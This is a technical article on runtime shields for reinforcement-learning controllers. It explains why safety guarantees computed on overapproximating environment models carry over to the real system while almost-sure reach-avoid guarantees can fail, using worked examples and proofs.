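# Safety guarantees for runtime shields built from overapproximating models

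## Shields, models and specifications

A runtime shield restricts a controller, at each step, to actions that the shield has computed to be safe. The controller is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means that it tried out actions and adjusted its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. This training does not ensure that the network will avoid harmful actions, either while it learns or afterwards, so a separate shield provides that assurance. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a specification and a model of the environment. The specification states what must never happen and sometimes what must eventually happen, and the model lists what each action can lead to.

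The model of the environment is rarely exact. A common solution is to use an overapproximation, which contains every behaviour the environment might show and some that it never shows. Whether a guarantee proved on such a model also holds in the environment depends on the type of guarantee, and the answer is different for "nothing bad happens" and "the task gets done".

The usual alternative to a shield is to subtract reward for bad outcomes and hope that the controller learns to avoid them. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes this as the difference between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas a shield makes the unsafe action unavailable. The same paper adds that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment.

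### Where a shield sits

A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the controller has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) used these terms in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, but later authors mostly write pre-shielding and post-shielding.

A pre-shield works only with a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Some standard algorithms have versions that do, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in Communications of the ACM. A post-shield works with almost any controller, even one that no longer learns, but it complicates training because, when it replaces an action, the reward belongs to the substitute and not to the action the controller proposed.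 Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two solutions. The learner can assign a penalty to the rejected action, or it can assign that action the reward its substitute earned. With either solution, the controller may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay on.

When actions are continuous, such as a motor torque, a shield can also swap an unsafe action for the nearest safe one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call this projection in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They compared it with plain replacement and with masking (their word for pre-shielding) on an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor. Every method kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

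The placement hardly matters for guarantees, because a shield of either kind can be converted into the other. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes how. The choices that a post-shield would pass through unchanged in each situation form a pre-shield. A pre-shield becomes a post-shield when it is given a rule that replaces any choice it doesn't allow with a safe one. A shield can therefore be treated as a function ν that assigns to each state s a set ν(s) of allowed actions. A policy is the rule by which the controller picks its actions, possibly at random and possibly depending on what has happened so far. An admissible policy takes only actions that the shield allows.

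### From circuits to learning controllers

Shields began in hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues considered circuits that are too complex to verify. Model checking proves that a finished design satisfies a logical specification, but it may not scale to these circuits. Reactive synthesis, a problem that Alonzo Church posed in 1962, automatically constructs a correct state machine from the specification. But it needs a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design is to build. Bloem and colleagues proposed synthesising only a shield, a much smaller component that enforces a handful of critical properties and leaves the rest to the design.

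Bloem and colleagues use the example of a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may have to handle pedestrians' buttons, the time of day and the weather, but the shield needs only the two lights and a signal for approaching emergency vehicles. It enforces three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have a phase of red before green passes from one road to the other. If the controller outputs green for both roads, the shield turns at least one light red in the same time step. Earlier runtime enforcers could halt a program or delay its actions until they proved harmless, but a traffic light must always show something, so the shield can do neither. Bloem and colleagues asked for correctness, meaning that the controller and shield together satisfy the properties even when the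 controller alone would not, and for minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes an output only when it must and then as little as possible.

That shield needed no model of the physical world, because its properties concern the lights, which the shield sets itself. Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning, where a shield may have to protect something it can't set directly, such as a car's distance from a cliff. That distance depends on the braking and steering of the past several seconds, so the shield has to step in while the car still has room to stop. Computing when to step in requires a model of how the environment responds to actions. Alshiekh and colleagues call this model an abstraction and require it to be conservative, meaning that it must allow everything the environment can do.

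One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and a valve that has just opened or closed must stay that way for at least three seconds. The exact flows are unknown, but the bounds are enough to synthesize a shield. The shield forbids opening the valve above a level of 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. When the water runs low, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed can lower the level by 3 litres.

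Shielding resembles supervisory control theory, which dates from the 1980s and in which a high-level controller disables some actions of the controllers below it. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related scheme for continuous systems, using a theorem prover for verification. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) places shields within the wider field of runtime enforcement, which covers all techniques for making a system obey a formal specification while it runs.

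### Transition graphs, Markov decision processes and games

A transition graph, the simplest model of an environment, has states (such as the cells of a grid), actions, and arrows. An arrow labelled a from state s to state t means that taking action a in s can lead to t. An action may have several arrows from the same state, because its outcome may be uncertain. Post(s, a) is the set of states that action a can lead to from s. A state is absorbing if every action taken in it leads only back to it.

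A Markov decision process (MDP) assigns a probability to each arrow in the transition graph. P(t | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state t, and it depends only on s and a. The running example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is a drone that delivers a package in windy weather. If the drone heads north from cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into cell 5B, where there is a building. The transition graph can be recovered from the MDP by keeping every arrow with positive probability and dropping the numbers.

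The same arrows also define a two-player game. The controller picks "north", and then its opponent, the environment, picks which arrow the drone follows. The opponent may pick the arrow into the building every time, however rare the gust is in reality. For "never crash", the same controllers are safe in the game and in the MDP, because a crash with any positive probability violates the specification. The game and the MDP can give different answers when the controller has to reach a goal.

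From here on, "real system" means the environment in which the controller acts, viewed as a transition graph that may not be fully known.

### How a model can differ from the real system

Let P be the transition probabilities of the real system and P′ those of the model, and suppose that both have the same states, the same available actions, and the same bad states and goal states. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, define two relations between them. A model is graph-preserving if, for all states s and t and every action a,

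P(t | s, a) > 0 ⟺ P′(t | s, a) > 0.

It has exactly the arrows of the real system, though the probabilities on them may be wrong. A model is overapproximating if, for all s, t and a,

P(t | s, a) > 0 ⟹ P′(t | s, a) > 0.

It contains every transition of the real system and possibly more. In terms of successor sets, Post(s, a) ⊆ Post′(s, a), where Post′ belongs to the model. A transition that is in the model but not in the real system is spurious. Reversing the implication gives an underapproximating model:

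P′(t | s, a) > 0 ⟹ P(t | s, a) > 0.

This one contains only transitions of the real system and possibly lacks some. A graph-preserving model is overapproximating and underapproximating at once.

The direction of inclusion between the model and the real system is easy to mix up. Just before their theorem on avoiding bad states, Carr and colleagues write that each transition of the model must exist in the real system, which describes an underapproximating model. Their formula and theorem correctly state the reverse, that each transition of the real system must exist in the model.

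People overapproximate because a precise model of an uncertain system takes large amounts of data or expert knowledge to build, whereas engineers often know the limits within which the system stays (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*). Suppose that a particular water tank always drains at half a litre per second. The model still includes transitions in which nothing drains in a second and others in which a full litre does. These transitions are spurious, and they make the shield stricter than this tank requires. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the safety check in any provably safe method may reject a safe action but must never pass an unsafe one, so the model has to cover everything relevant to safety that the real system can do.

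Such a model may be hard to obtain. Existing shields typically assume that the safety-relevant dynamics are known, a requirement that Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call "seldom met in practice". For each state and action, they use samples to estimate a set of probability distributions that contains the true one with high confidence, then compute a shield that is safe for the worst distribution in the set. *RECREG* (2026) offers three modes, with weaker guarantees when less is known about the transition probabilities. If the probabilities are fully known, safety holds from the first step of training. If they are estimated from data, the guarantee is statistical. Without an explicit model, the only guarantee is that the learned safety estimate converges. More generally, Heck and colleagues write that a shield enforces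 safe decisions "within the assumed model".

### Three specifications

Let AVOID be the set of bad states and REACH the set of goal states, where every state in either set is absorbing. For a policy π that starts in state s, Pr(AVOID) and Pr(REACH) are the probabilities of ever entering these sets.

The avoid specification requires Pr(AVOID) = 0. The almost-sure reach-avoid specification, which Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) study in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, requires Pr(AVOID) = 0 and Pr(REACH) = 1. The worst-case reach-avoid specification does not use probabilities. It requires every path that the environment can produce against the policy to avoid bad states and eventually reach a goal state.

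A policy that satisfies a reach-avoid specification in the worst case, by reaching the goal along every path, also satisfies it almost surely, meaning with probability one. The converse does not hold. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin until it lands heads will succeed with probability one, but an endless run of tails is still a possible path, even though it has probability zero. An opponent who could choose how the coin lands would choose that path, so success is almost sure but not guaranteed in the worst case.

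Specifications also differ in whether they require a system to avoid something or to reach a goal. A violation of an avoid specification happens at a definite moment, and a finite record of the run up to that moment proves it. No finite record can prove that a system will never reach its goal, because after a thousand steps without success it may still succeed at step 1,001. Computer scientists call requirements of the avoiding kind safety properties, and those that no finite record can refute liveness properties. Adding a deadline turns a requirement to reach a goal into a safety property. For example, "The drone must arrive within 30 minutes" is a safety property because a 30-minute record without an arrival proves a violation.

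The winning region of a specification is the set of states from which some policy satisfies it. In a finite system this set depends only on the arrows, not on the sizes of the positive probabilities, so a shield for these specifications needs only a transition graph. For the avoid specification, the computation works backwards from the bad states. It repeatedly adds every state in which each available action has at least one arrow into the set collected so far. When there are no more states to add, the states outside the set form the winning region. In the drone example, cell 4A is added in the first round because heading north and heading east can both end in a building. The procedure takes time linear in the size of the graph.

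A shield then allows exactly those actions that cannot lead out of the winning region. Since engineers compute it on the model, both the successors and the region are the model's:

ν(s) = { a : Post′(s, a) ⊆ W′ }.

For the avoid specification, this is also the most permissive shield possible on that model. If a policy satisfies the specification on the model, the shield never blocks its actions.

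A shield alone does not guarantee a reach-avoid specification. It can keep the controller among states from which the goal is attainable, but the controller could circle among those states forever. Carr and colleagues therefore also require the controller's policy to be fair, meaning that in any situation it meets infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. A policy that picks at random among all the allowed actions is fair. If the model is exact, every fair and admissible policy satisfies the almost-sure reach-avoid specification from any state of the winning region.

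### An example with four states

A cart starts at s and should reach a goal g. A short track leads straight to g but passes close to a pit x. A longer route leads to the foot of a ramp r, with g on the other side. At the ramp, the cart can push uphill or return to s. In the real system, the cart always reaches g when it takes the short track, and it always rolls back when it pushes because the ramp is too steep. The people who built the model knew neither fact, so they allowed for the cart slipping into the pit on the short track and for a push carrying it over the top of the ramp.

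| State | Action | Next state in the real system | Possible next states in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (start) | short | g | g or x |
| s (start) | long | r | r |
| r (ramp) | push | r | r or g |
| r (ramp) | back | s | s |
| g (goal) | any | g | g |
| x (pit) | any | x | x |

Here AVOID = {x} and REACH = {g}. The model is overapproximating because it contains every transition of the real system. It is not graph-preserving because it also has two spurious transitions, from s to x under "short" and from r to g under "push". The probabilities in the model can be any positive numbers. An overapproximating model is not necessarily pessimistic, because spurious transitions can add opportunities, as the one into the goal does here, as well as dangers, as the one into the pit does.

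Suppose someone computes a shield on the model and proves that, in the model, every admissible policy, or every fair and admissible one, satisfies a specification. A guarantee of never entering a bad state still holds when the controller runs under this shield in the real system, but a guarantee of reaching the goal with probability one can fail, even for a fair policy.

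## Why an avoid guarantee carries over to the real system

For each state and action, an overapproximating model includes every next state the real system can reach, and may include others it cannot. The shield's computation has therefore already accounted for whatever the real system does next. The proof that an avoid guarantee carries over to the real system applies this fact once per time step.

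### Computing the winning region

Instead of growing the set of dangerous states backwards from the bad ones, one can shrink the set of all other states. The result is the same, but this version makes the proof easier:

1. Start with all states that are not bad. Call this set W₀.
2. Go through the current set Wᵢ and remove every state in which each available action has at least one model successor outside Wᵢ. Call the remaining set Wᵢ₊₁.
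3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing. The set that is left is W′, the model's winning region.
4. In each state, allow exactly the actions whose model successors all lie in W′.

In symbols, each pass computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wᵢ : Post′(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ for some available action a },

and step 4 gives the shield ν defined earlier. The loop must end, because the number of states is finite and every pass except the last removes at least one. W′ is a fixpoint, meaning that another pass would leave it unchanged. Computer scientists call the corresponding two-player game a safety game.

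In the cart example, W₀ = {s, r, g}, which is every state except the pit x. At s, the action "long" leads only to r. At r, "back" leads only to s, and at g every action stays at g. Each state therefore has an action that keeps the cart inside the set, so the first pass removes nothing and W′ = {s, r, g}. At r, the shield allows both actions. At s, it allows "long" and blocks "short", whose model successors are g and x, so the cart never enters x.

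Blocking "short" is unnecessary on the real track, where that action always leads to g. But the model also fits a track on which the cart sometimes slips into the pit, so nobody who has only the model could safely allow "short". Alshiekh and colleagues prove this in general. For any action their shield blocks, they construct an environment that is consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, and in which taking the action creates a positive probability of a violation, whatever the controller does afterwards.

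The cart example is too simple to show why the passes have to repeat, so the next example is a car driving towards a cliff. Its state is its distance from the edge, in cells, and its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step the car brakes (its speed falls by 1, but not below 0), holds its speed, or accelerates (its speed rises by 1, up to 3), and then moves forward at the new speed. Every state with a distance of zero or less is bad. The table shows which pass of the algorithm removes which state.

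| Speed | 1 cell away | 2 cells away | 3 cells away | 4 or more cells away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| 2 | pass 1 | stays | stays | stays |
| 3 | pass 1 | pass 1 | pass 2 | stays |

At speed 2 and one cell from the edge, even braking moves the car forward by one cell, so pass 1 removes this state. At speed 3 and three cells from the edge, braking takes the car to speed 2 and one cell from the edge. Pass 1 keeps this state because braking does not take the car over the edge, but pass 2 removes it because braking was the only safe option and leads to the state that pass 1 removed. Pass 3 removes nothing.

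Here the state must include the speed, because distance alone does not determine whether the car can stop. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) use a short history of positions as the state instead of modelling speed by hand. This works because speed is the difference between successive positions, and acceleration is the difference between successive speeds. A limit on the k-th such difference depends on k + 1 positions, but the shield needs to store only k of them, because the possible next position supplies the last one. Cano and colleagues also prove that, for every k ≥ 2, there are cases where no shield with a shorter memory works.

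Cano and colleagues' algorithm removes actions instead of states. It first removes every action that could violate the specification in one step. Whenever a history has no actions left, it removes every action that could lead to that history. It can remove each action at most once per history, so it must stop. When there are limits on several differences, they save time by solving for one limit after another, starting with position, and discarding histories already found to be losing. In one car game on a grid of 540 by 120 positions, this took 24.3 seconds, whereas solving for all the limits at once exceeded the one-minute timeout.

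In an ordinary safety game, the state contains everything relevant. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates the classical result that the most permissive winning strategy for such a game is unique and depends only on the current state. A shield for an avoid specification can therefore be a lookup table.

### Why the shield never runs out of actions

A shield that blocks every action deadlocks the controller. In software this may only stop the program, but a moving car keeps going.

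Deadlocks cannot occur inside W′, because ν(s) is never empty for a state s in W′. The algorithm stops only when every remaining state has an action whose model successors all remain too, and ν allows that action. For states outside W′, ν(s) is always empty. Bad states are absorbing, so no action leads out of them, and the algorithm would not have removed any other state that had an action leading only into W′.

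Now suppose that a shield forbids an action only if the very next state could be bad. When the car is three cells from the cliff at speed 3, this shield forbids it to hold its speed but allows it to brake. Braking leaves the car one cell from the edge at speed 2. From there, braking, holding and accelerating all take the car over the edge, so the shield forbids all three and the car has no safe action left. The repeated passes prevent this by removing the states from which the car can no longer be saved, then the states that lead inevitably to those, and so on.

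A post-shield depends on the same property, since it can replace an unsafe action only if a safe one exists. Alshiekh and colleagues pick an arbitrary but fixed substitute from the actions that lead back into the winning region.

Published definitions differ on whether a shield may deadlock. Alshiekh and colleagues require it to offer at least one action at every step, and Cano and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of a winning strategy. Carr and colleagues restrict which actions a shield may allow but do not require it to allow any, so a shield that blocks every action satisfies their definition. They warn that shields for avoid specifications may deadlock by blocking all actions, and they use reach-avoid shields instead. The shield ν from the fixpoint can deadlock only outside W′.

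### The proof by induction

If the model overapproximates the real system and a run of the real system starts in a state s₀ of W′, the run stays in W′ forever and never enters a bad state, provided the controller takes only actions that ν allows.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The run starts in W′ by assumption. Suppose that it is in W′ after t steps, in state sₜ, and that the controller takes an allowed action aₜ. Then

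sₜ₊₁ ∈ Post(sₜ, aₜ) ⊆ Post′(sₜ, aₜ) ⊆ W′.

The model is overapproximating, so the next state of the real system is also a successor in the model. All model successors lie in W′ because ν allows the action, so the run is still in W′ after t + 1 steps. W′ contains no bad states, because W₀ contained none and the algorithm never adds any. The run also never reaches a deadlock, because ν allows at least one action in every state of W′.

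The argument does not use probabilities. It shows that no run enters a bad state, which is stronger than Pr(AVOID) = 0 because it also rules out runs of probability zero. It holds for any policy that takes only allowed actions, even if the policy is random, depends on the whole history, or changes after every step because the controller is still learning.

The proof also works for any set W′ that contains no bad states, provided that the shield allows at least one action in each of its states and the allowed actions lead only back into the set. Such a set is called an inductive invariant, and it doesn't have to be the largest one possible. Engineers can write down a candidate and prove that it has these properties without computing a fixpoint, which is useful for continuous systems because they have infinitely many states.

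Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x and moves at speed v, and its brakes slow it down at a rate B. The invariant is

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e,

which means that the train could still stop in time if it braked now. The controller may always brake. It may accelerate at rate A only if the train could still stop in time after accelerating for T seconds, the longest time until the next decision:

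x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

For example, a train that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres to stop. If it can accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and makes a decision at least once a second, it may accelerate only when at least 230.4 metres remain. At any shorter distance the shield replaces acceleration with braking. The model allows the next decision to come at any moment within the T seconds, so the guarantee still holds when the timing is irregular.

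The fixpoint adds permissiveness, since no other shield that guarantees the avoid specification on this model can allow more. Let V be any set that satisfies the three conditions on the model. V contains no bad states, so it lies inside W₀. If V lies inside Wᵢ, the next pass removes none of V's states, because each has an action whose model successors all stay in V. So V also lies inside Wᵢ₊₁, and by induction inside W′.

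This property does not hold for all specifications. In parity games, the winning condition can also require certain states to recur forever. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz) shows that such a game may have no winning strategy that allows everything the other winning strategies allow.

### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on five assumptions:

- **The model contains every real transition.** The proof uses this only for states in W′ and actions that ν allows.
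- **The run starts in W′.** In a state outside W′, the model offers no way to rule out a violation, and ν allows nothing.
- **The states match, and the model labels every truly bad state as bad.** Labelling additional states as bad makes the shield stricter but not unsafe.
- **The real system offers the actions that the shield allows.** Otherwise a state may belong to W′ only because of an emergency brake that the car does not have.
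- **The shield receives the current state.** If the sensors leave several states possible, looking up ν(s) for a single guess is not enough.

Feng and colleagues state such assumptions in their definition of a compatible environment. The definition maps each state of the environment to a state of the model and relates the environment's actions to the model's. It also requires the model to permit each real transition, but only where the invariant holds and the shield allows the action. Their safety theorem also requires the run to start inside the invariant.

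Because the requirement covers only allowed actions, it is weaker than strict overapproximation. Suppose that "short" could also throw the real cart back to the foot of the ramp. The model lacks this transition, so it would not be strictly overapproximating, but the guarantee would still hold because the shield never lets the cart take "short". The model also doesn't have to describe correctly what happens inside the pit. But engineers know which parts of the model matter only after they have computed the shield, so they normally aim to include every transition when they build the model.

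Bad-state labels need as much care as transitions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield will not protect against a state wrongly labeled harmless in the model. The article adds that a shield can keep a system out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

### Models that accept every trace

If an environment has infinitely many states, a finite model cannot have the same ones. Alshiekh and colleagues' definition of an abstraction avoids this problem by comparing sequences of observations instead of individual transitions. A function f assigns a label to each state of the environment. For the water tank, three labels suffice: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. The environment and the controller together produce a trace, which is a sequence of labels and actions.

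The model is a deterministic automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace and updates its state after each step. Some of its states form a set F. The automaton is an abstraction of the environment if it stays in F on every trace the environment can produce. It may also stay in F on traces the environment cannot produce, which represent spurious behaviour.

An overapproximating transition graph is a special case of Alshiekh and colleagues' definition. In this case, each state is its own label, and the automaton leaves F as soon as one state follows another by a transition that is not in the graph. If the graph contains every real transition, the automaton stays in F on every real trace. The definition is more general because the automaton's states can be completely different from the environment's, as long as the labels and actions contain what the specification needs.

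To compute the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues run this automaton alongside a second one that tracks the specification. Each pair of states, one from each automaton, is a state of a safety game. A pair is safe if the run has not violated the specification so far, or if the model automaton has already left F. Leaving F means that the environment has done something the model excludes, which counts as a win for the controller. Without this rule, the environment could win through behaviour that is impossible in reality, and the shield would block actions unnecessarily. For the water tank, the game has 602 states, most of them winning.

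The correctness proof applies the same induction to pairs of states. The run begins in a winning pair, and for every possible next label, the allowed actions lead only to winning pairs. The run can therefore violate the specification only after the environment departs from the model, which never happens if the automaton accepts every trace of the environment.

### The direction of the inclusion

Carr and colleagues state in Theorem 5 that if a model overapproximates the real system, a shield for an avoid specification on the model is also a shield for that specification on the real system. They work with belief supports, the sets of states that the system may be in, but when the controller sees the current state, each set contains only that state. Definition 2 then calls ν a shield for a specification if each allowed action from a state that is winning for the specification leads only to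 winning states. By Theorem 2, if ν is a shield for an avoid specification, every admissible policy satisfies that specification.

In both the conference paper and the preprint by Carr and colleagues, the inclusion is reversed in the sentence that introduces Theorem 5, but the formal definition is correct.

Carr and colleagues' 2025 paper on building shields from submodels reverses the implication in its formula for overapproximating models. It defines a model as overapproximating if P(t | s, a) > 0 whenever P′(t | s, a) > 0, which is the condition for an underapproximating model. The paper's next sentence gives the correct relation in words, so this too looks like a slip, but anyone who implements the formula as printed will get a shield without a guarantee.

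Swapping the two columns of the cart's table shows why. Suppose "short" can lead to either g or x on the real track but always leads to g in the model. Pushing at the ramp can also succeed on the real track but never does in the model. Every transition of the model exists in the real system, so the model satisfies the reversed condition. The algorithm again finds W′ = {s, r, g}. In the model, "short" now leads only to g, so the shield allows it, and the real cart can fall into the pit on its first move. The proof fails at the step Post(s, short) ⊆ Post′(s, short), because x is in the left set but not the right.

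The correct check for overapproximation is whether every transition that can occur in the real system is also in the model. A recorded transition that is missing from the model therefore disproves overapproximation. The model may still contain transitions that nobody has ever observed.

### Repairing the theorem

Even with the inclusion in the correct direction, Theorem 5 does not hold literally under Definition 2, because the real system may have more winning states than the model. Let W be the real system's winning region for the avoid specification. W always contains W′, because the actions that keep a run inside W′ in the model also do so in the real system. But W may also contain states that are losing in the model only because of spurious transitions.

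Definition 2 restricts a shield only in winning states. A shield for the model therefore has to meet the definition's conditions only in W′ and may allow anything in the other states of W. To be a shield for the real system, it would have to meet the conditions in all of W.

A counterexample adds a ledge u beside the pit, where the cart can go left or right. In the real system, "left" always leads to g and "right" always leads to x. In the model, "right" also always leads to x, but "left" can lead to either g or x because the cart may slip.

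| Action at u | Next state in the real system | Possible next states in the model |
|---|---|---|
| left | g | g or x |
| right | x | x |

In the model, both actions at u can end in the pit, so u is not a winning state and a shield for the model may allow both. In the real system, u is winning because the cart can go left, so Definition 2 requires a shield to block "right" there. A shield for the model that allows both actions at u is therefore not a shield for the real system, even though the model is overapproximating.

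The theorem becomes correct when it refers to runs that start in the model's winning region:

*Let the model overapproximate the real system, and let ν be a shield for the model and an avoid specification in the sense of Definition 2. Then every run of the real system that starts in W′ and takes only actions allowed by ν stays in W′ and never enters a bad state.*

The induction above uses only what ν allows inside W′, so it proves this statement. A run that starts in W′ never reaches u, so the actions ν allows at u do not matter. If ν also allows at least one action in every state of W′, as the fixpoint shield does, the run cannot deadlock either.

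One can also keep the theorem's original wording and restrict the shield instead. In every state, the fixpoint shield allows an action only if all the action's successors in the model lie in W′. The action's real successors then also lie in W′, and hence in W, so this shield satisfies Definition 2 on the real system. At u, it satisfies the definition by allowing no actions.

Carr and colleagues (2025) define a shield differently, as a rule under which all admissible policies satisfy the specification. With this definition, an avoid guarantee carries over to the real system for a fixed starting state and a correctly defined overapproximating model. Every run of the real system is also a run of the model, so if no admissible policy can reach a bad state in the model, none can do so in the real system. This definition doesn't help a cart that starts on the ledge either, because no policy is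 safe from there in the model. The cart needs a more precise model that rules out slipping when it goes left.

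## Reaching the goal with probability one needs more than overapproximation

A cart that moves back and forth forever between the start and the foot of the ramp never falls into the pit, but it never reaches the goal g either. So it satisfies the avoid specification but violates the almost-sure reach-avoid specification. If the model only overapproximates the real system, a reach-avoid shield still keeps the cart out of the pit, but it may keep the cart from reaching g.

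### Productive regions

For the avoid specification, it is enough that every state in the region has an action certain to keep the controller inside. Junges and colleagues call such a region deadlock-free. For the reach-avoid specification, they require a productive region, in which every state has a path to a goal state and no action on the path can lead outside the region. If wind takes a drone off its path, the drone lands in another state of the region, which has its own path to a goal. Every productive region is also deadlock-free, because the first action on the path is safe and goal states are absorbing.

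The largest productive region is the winning region of the almost-sure reach-avoid specification. *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (Chatterjee and Łącki, 2013) uses the corresponding result for reaching a target with probability one. The states from which this is possible form the largest set that meets two conditions. The global condition is that every state has a path to the target inside the set. The local condition is that no random outcome leads out of the set. Avoiding bad states needs no third condition because bad states are absorbing. A run that enters one never reaches the goal, so a policy that reaches the goal with probability one enters bad states with probability zero.

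A simple algorithm finds the region by enforcing the two conditions in turn:

1. Start with all states that are not bad.
2. In each remaining state, keep only the actions whose model successors all lie in the current set.
3. Remove every state from which the remaining actions offer no path to a goal state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until step 3 removes nothing.

The shield allows every action left at the end. It can be stricter than an avoid shield on the same model. If the track had a siding from which the cart could never return, an avoid shield would let the cart roll into it, since nothing bad happens there, but the reach-avoid shield would block it because the cart could not reach g from there. The reach-avoid region also takes longer to compute. The avoid region takes linear time, whereas the best general algorithms Chatterjee and Łącki knew of in 2013 took time proportional to m · min(√m,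 n^(2/3)) for n states and m transitions.

### Why a fair policy reaches the goal

The shield cannot make the controller follow the path. At the ramp, the model's shield allows both "push" and "back", and a controller that always picks "back" stays in the region forever. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) reports the same limit for a richer class of specifications, in which several conditions must each hold again and again. If the environment behaves as assumed, the paper's shield keeps these conditions achievable from every state the system visits, but the paper notes that the shield does not enforce them.

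Theorem 1 of Junges and colleagues therefore covers only fair policies, which never stop trying any allowed action. Under a reach-avoid shield, every fair and admissible policy that starts in the winning region satisfies the specification. Like Carr and colleagues, they state this for belief supports. They add in Remark 1 that, for an avoid specification, a deadlock-free region is enough and the policy need not be fair.

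Suppose first that the policy has finite memory. The policy and the system together then form a finite Markov chain. With probability one, a run of this chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. Let C be any such set. Each state in C has a path to the goal. Since the policy is fair, it takes the first action on this path infinitely often. The next state on the path is a possible outcome of that action, so it also belongs to C. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so C contains a goal state.

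A controller that is still learning may have no finite description, but a similar argument applies. If a run visits a state infinitely often, a fair policy takes the next action on the path to the goal infinitely often. Each time, the run moves to the next state on the path with the same positive probability p. The probability of missing that state n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so with probability one the run visits that state infinitely often too. The same reasoning applies to each later state on the path, so the run reaches the goal with probability one.

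### A cart that never arrives

On the cart's model, the algorithm finds the same winning region {s, r, g} as for the avoid specification and the same shield, which blocks only "short". Every state has a path to the goal, because "long" followed by a successful "push" leads from s to g. By Theorem 1, a cart that chooses between "push" and "back" by coin toss at the ramp reaches g with probability one in the model.

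On the real track, "long" takes the cart to r, "push" leaves it at r, and "back" returns it to s. The cart moves between s and r forever and reaches g with probability zero. The policy is fair and admissible, so the model causes the failure. On the real track, "short" always leads straight to g, but the shield blocks it.

Both spurious transitions contribute to this result. The table shows what happens when the model contains neither, one or both of them.

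| Spurious transitions in the model | Winning region on the model | Allowed at s | Fair policy on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | {s, r, g} | short, long | reaches g with probability one |
| s to x under "short" | {g} | nothing | has no allowed action at s |
| r to g under "push" | {s, r, g} | short, long | reaches g with probability one |
| both | {s, r, g} | long | circles forever |

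If the model contains only the spurious danger, the algorithm finds no safe path from s and removes both s and r, so the engineers learn before deployment that they cannot guarantee anything from s. If it contains only the spurious opportunity, the shield still allows "short", and a fair policy eventually takes it. If it contains both, the shield blocks the real route, and the algorithm misses the problem because the model includes a nonexistent route over the ramp. On a track without the action "short", the spurious opportunity alone would produce a false guarantee.

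### All transitions or some transition

Extra transitions in the model affect the two conditions on a productive region differently. One condition is staying in the region, which requires every successor of every allowed action to lie in W′. The real system has the model's transitions minus the spurious ones, and removing transitions cannot violate a requirement on all of them. So if this condition holds in the model, it also holds in the real system.

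A path to the goal needs a transition at each step, so removing a transition can leave no path, as happens in the cart example. The inclusion Post(s, a) ⊆ Post′(s, a) means that every real successor is a model successor, but the proof of reaching the goal needs the converse, that every model successor is a real successor.

An overapproximating model can still prove that a goal is out of reach, because if the model contains no path from a state to the goal, the real system contains none either. Engineers can therefore use the model to prove that a siding is a dead end, but not that the ramp is passable.

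Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Follow the STARs*, which presents a shield that enforces progress as well as safety. They write that dropping the assumption of a known transition graph would require abstractions that overapproximate for safety and underapproximate for reaching goals, and they leave this to future work.

### What a transition stands for

An arrow in a model also means different things under the two specifications. Under the avoid specification, it means that a transition may happen, so the shield must allow for it. Under the almost-sure specification, it means that the transition will eventually happen if the controller tries often enough. An engineer who adds an arrow out of caution therefore assumes less about the system under the avoid specification but more under the almost-sure one.

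Research on automated planning makes this assumption explicit. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) compares two standard ways of planning when actions have several possible outcomes. Strong planning treats the outcomes as an adversary's choices. Strong-cyclic planning assumes that they are fair, meaning that if a run visits a state infinitely often, each possible outcome of the action planned there also follows it infinitely often. Rodriguez and colleagues prove that a policy is a strong-cyclic solution exactly when all its fair runs reach the goal.

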